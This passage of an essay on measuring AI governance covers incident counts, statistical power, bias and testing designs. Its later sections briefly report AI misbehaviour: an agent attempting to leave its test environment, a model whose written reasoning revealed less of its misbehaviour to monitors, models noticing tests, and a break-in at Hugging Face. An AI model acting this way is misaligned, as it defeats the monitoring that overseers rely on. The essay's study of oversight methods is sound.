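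Fixed indicators make the results easier to check than a panel's overall grades. But a zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. This limitation matters most for the scores on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had poor security, while others may have kept their methods secret to avoid helping thieves.

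The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, but they may have signed early because they already did much of what the White House wanted. Researchers would need scores from before the companies signed to separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment soon after making it, partly to clarify what the companies would have done anyway.

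### Counting incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* studies failures instead of policies, using 480 incidents selected from 1,365 records in a public database. The researchers ran automated searches of the reports for signs of nine practices, such as monitoring and notifying the authorities, that the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework or European data protection law calls for. In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act describes.

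Organisations discovered 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. The researchers classed 87.5% of these as at least partly meeting the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the other 456. Because of this difference, they advise putting internal monitoring first.

Much of this difference comes from how they defined compliance. They judged whether an organisation had monitored its system partly by how the incident came to light, so an incident that the organisation's own monitoring discovered was very likely to count as monitored. The comparison provides little evidence about whether monitoring leads to better behaviour in other respects, and none about whether it reduces harm.

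According to the study, incidents resolved quietly rarely reach a public database. A keyword search also can't find a safeguard that a news report didn't mention. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so "non-compliant" in the study doesn't mean anyone broke the law. The study is more useful as a description of how failures become public. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts exposed 95% of these incidents.

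Incident counts become especially misleading when someone uses them to compare organisations. Take two firms of the same size, with invented rates:

| | Firm with strong governance | Firm with weak governance |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 5 | 10 |
| Share detected | 80% | 30% |
| Reported incidents | 4 | 3 |

Governance has halved the number of incidents here, but the better firm looks worse in the reports because governance has also multiplied detection by about 2.7. This happens whenever governance improves detection by a larger factor than it reduces incidents.

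To compare two firms' incident counts correctly, we need to estimate how many incidents each firm misses. If one firm detects 80% of its incidents and reports four, it had about five. If the other detects 30% and reports three, it had about ten. But neither firm knows its detection rate without testing it.

### Why comparing a few developers doesn't work

Even perfect detection would leave too few developers to compare. Suppose that each firm without a certain form of governance has a 5% chance of a serious incident in a year, and that governance cuts this to 2.5%. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and they use the usual 5% standard for ruling out luck. The number of firms they need in each group is roughly

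n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly risks. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% standard, and 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. With risks of 0.05 and 0.025, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0244) / 0.000625 ≈ 900.

In groups of that size, the researchers would expect about 45 incidents without governance and 22 or 23 with it. But there are perhaps ten leading developers in the world. If five had governance and five did not, there would be a 68% chance that neither group had an incident in a given year. The study would have to run for about 180 years to collect as much data, and the companies and their models would not stay comparable for that long.

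With so few companies to compare, a single accident can reverse the result. An observer could have counted OpenAI among the more careful developers in June 2026 and called it the leading example of carelessness in August. In both months, the observer would have had too little data to tell how much of OpenAI's record was due to governance and how much to luck.

**Selection.** If companies that adopt governance differ from those that don't, a larger sample won't remove the resulting bias. In an invented case, cautious companies have a 2% yearly risk of an incident, bold ones have 10%, and governance affects neither. If 80% of adopters but only 20% of non-adopters are cautious, the average risk is 3.6% for adopters and 8.4% for non-adopters, so governance appears to cut the risk by more than half. The bias can also run the other way. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on the largest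 developers of powerful models, so the law might appear to cause incidents in a simple comparison with smaller companies.

**Reverse causation.** Incidents also lead companies to adopt governance. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that more than half of the organisations studied planned to invest in AI security and governance tools after their breach. A researcher who visited them a year later would find many new tools at companies that had been breached. OpenAI likewise tightened its monitoring because of the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring governance before the incidents they count, as Ellul and Yerramilli did when they compared banks' risk departments before the financial crisis with losses during it.

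Comparing one company before and after a change avoids the bias from some differences between companies, but introduces another. Suppose a firm averages four incidents a year, has eight in an unlucky year, and sets up an AI committee in response. The next year it will probably have about four again even if the committee does nothing, but its managers may believe the committee halved the number of incidents.

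Comparing accident rates is impractical for the rare disasters that matter most. Researchers would need about 47,000 firms in each group to detect a fall in yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.05%. Ten years without a disaster also can't rule out a yearly risk of almost 26%, because a developer with a 26% risk would still have about a 5% chance of such a record. Evidence about these dangers has to come from smaller failures and from tests of whether the safeguards work.

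### Studies that follow companies over time

A panel study collects data on the same companies every year. It can compare the change in incidents at companies that adopted governance with the change at similar companies that did not, which removes the effect of differences between them that stay constant. No published panel study seems to link companies' AI governance to incidents, losses or the reliability of their systems.

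*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation* (Xiong, 2025) used 2,452 earnings call transcripts from large American companies and 2,670 yearly observations to link managers' attention to responsible AI with their companies' patents between 2011 and 2021. It suggests that more attention to responsible AI can strengthen innovation, which is some evidence against the view that governance stifles new ideas. However, managers can talk about responsible AI without changing how their company builds it, and patents do not measure safety.

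*Exploring the impact of responsible AI governance on corporate performance* (2025) uses a stronger method called difference-in-differences. Researchers take the change at companies affected by governance and subtract the change at unaffected companies over the same period. If errors fell by 30% at the affected companies and 20% at the others, they would credit governance with 10 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without governance. However, the study measures corporate performance, and a company can perform well while harming its customers or job applicants.

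Researchers can also use incidents as the outcome. *When Automation Meets Accountability* (El Ghoul, Guedhami and colleagues, 2026) combined international data on industrial robots with counts of companies' environmental, social and governance incidents, and found that more robots were associated with more frequent incidents. A similar study could test AI governance instead by replacing the robot data with yearly records of which companies reviewed, tested or audited their AI.

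The data on governance may soon exist, because the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO described their survey as a pilot and intend to repeat it. If they keep following the same companies, researchers could match the answers to later lawsuits, product recalls or regulators' findings. These would be better measures of harm than companies' own reports because a company can't reduce them just by not looking for problems, although it might still hide some failures from regulators. Researchers would also need to check whether a company had changed its governance or only begun to disclose existing practices.

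### Designs that organisations could use now

**Staggered introduction.** Large organisations can compare their own departments without waiting for such studies. For example, a bank with 24 customer service teams that use an AI agent might want to know whether weekly checks of the agent's answers reduce mistakes. It could introduce the checks in six teams each quarter, choosing the order by lottery. Every team would get them within a year, which managers may accept more readily than leaving some teams out permanently.

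The teams still waiting for the checks show what would have happened without them. If the vendor updates the agent and errors fall in every team, the bank won't mistake that fall for an effect of the checks. The lottery matters because managers would otherwise tend to start with the keenest teams or the ones with the most problems.

The bank must also count mistakes in the same way for every team. If it relied on the new checks to find them, the teams with checks would seem to make more mistakes. Instead, a separate group of reviewers could mark a random sample of answers from all 24 teams without knowing which teams had started the checks.

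By the formula above, detecting a fall in mistakes from 2% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 answers in each group. The bank would actually need more, because answers from the same team tend to resemble one another. If just 0.5% of the variation in mistakes came from differences between teams, and reviewers marked 1,000 answers from each team, the bank would need about 65 teams in each group instead of 11. To detect a fall from 2% to 1%, it would need about 14 teams in each group. Twenty-four teams in total might therefore be enough to detect a large effect, especially since the bank can also compare each team with its own earlier results.

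Developers could use the same method for review procedures or monitoring rules in their research teams. When one mistake could be disastrous, every team should have the basic safeguard, but developers could still vary something less important, such as how much detail an alert contains or whether a second person has to confirm that the alert is false.

**Seeded faults.** An organisation can estimate how many problems its checks miss by planting known ones. A hospital could add a summary that omits a patient's allergy to the set its doctors check, while making sure nobody uses it for treatment. An AI committee could receive a proposal whose vendor had left out the results for older patients without saying so.

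The results can correct misleading incident counts like those of the two firms above. Suppose each firm plants 20 faults, and the well-governed one finds 16 while the other finds six. Allowing for chance in those tests, the well-governed firm's four reports correspond to about 4 to 7 actual incidents, and the other firm's three correspond to about 6 to 21. These ranges overlap, but with 100 planted faults each and the same detection rates, they would narrow to roughly 5 to 6 and 8 to 14, and the firm with more reports would clearly be the safer one over that period. The next year would still be hard to predict, because the number of incidents also varies by chance.

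Planted faults are useful only if they resemble real ones. The people who plant them can include only faults they have thought of, which are probably easier to find than the rest. Staff and AI models may also detect that they are being tested.

An organisation can check its estimate of how many errors occur by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Suppose automated monitoring finds 40 errors, staff find 30, and 12 are on both lists. Staff have then found 12 of the monitor's 40, or 30%. If they find other errors at the same rate, their 30 represent about 100 errors. The two lists together contain 58, so both methods missed about 42. The true number is probably higher, because both methods tend to find the obvious errors.

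**Near-miss rates.** Near misses are common enough to count. If companies average ten a year and governance cuts that to five, a study with about five companies in each group could detect the change within a year, provided the companies were otherwise alike and detected near misses equally well. Real companies differ, so a study would need more, but far fewer than 900.

Encouraging staff to report near misses raises the number reported, so a better measure is events that a computer records automatically, such as an agent's attempts to reach a forbidden system per 10,000 tasks. OpenAI made a comparison of this kind when it replayed employees' old tasks on GPT-6 Astra, which triggered fewer alerts than the model it was compared with. Using the same tasks for both models made the comparison fairer, but part of the fall in alerts could have come from worse detection, because Astra's written reasoning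 revealed less of its misbehaviour.

The near misses also need to have the same causes as the disaster. An agent that makes fewer spelling mistakes isn't necessarily less likely to break into another company's computers. An agent's attempt to leave its test environment, stopped only by a barrier, is much closer to what happened at Hugging Face.

**Advance registration.** Before introducing a new form of governance, an organisation can write down what result would count as failure. Medical researchers register trials in a similar way, partly so that they can't measure ten things and report only the one that improved. If governance has no effect on ten independent measures, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

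For the bank's weekly checks, the document could name the sampling method, the kinds of mistake that count, and who will do the analysis and when. It might state that the bank will stop or redesign the checks if mistakes have not fallen by at least a quarter after a year. An outside auditor could keep a dated copy, which would make it harder for managers to change the target after seeing the results.

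A developer could do the same for its release reviews. It might register predictions that staff will respond to at least 95 of 100 planted violations within 30 minutes, and that outside testers will find no serious ability that its own review missed. Both predictions could be proved wrong within months. A promise to avoid disaster for a year would be a weaker test, because a company with no governance and a 5% yearly risk of disaster would have a 95% chance of keeping it.
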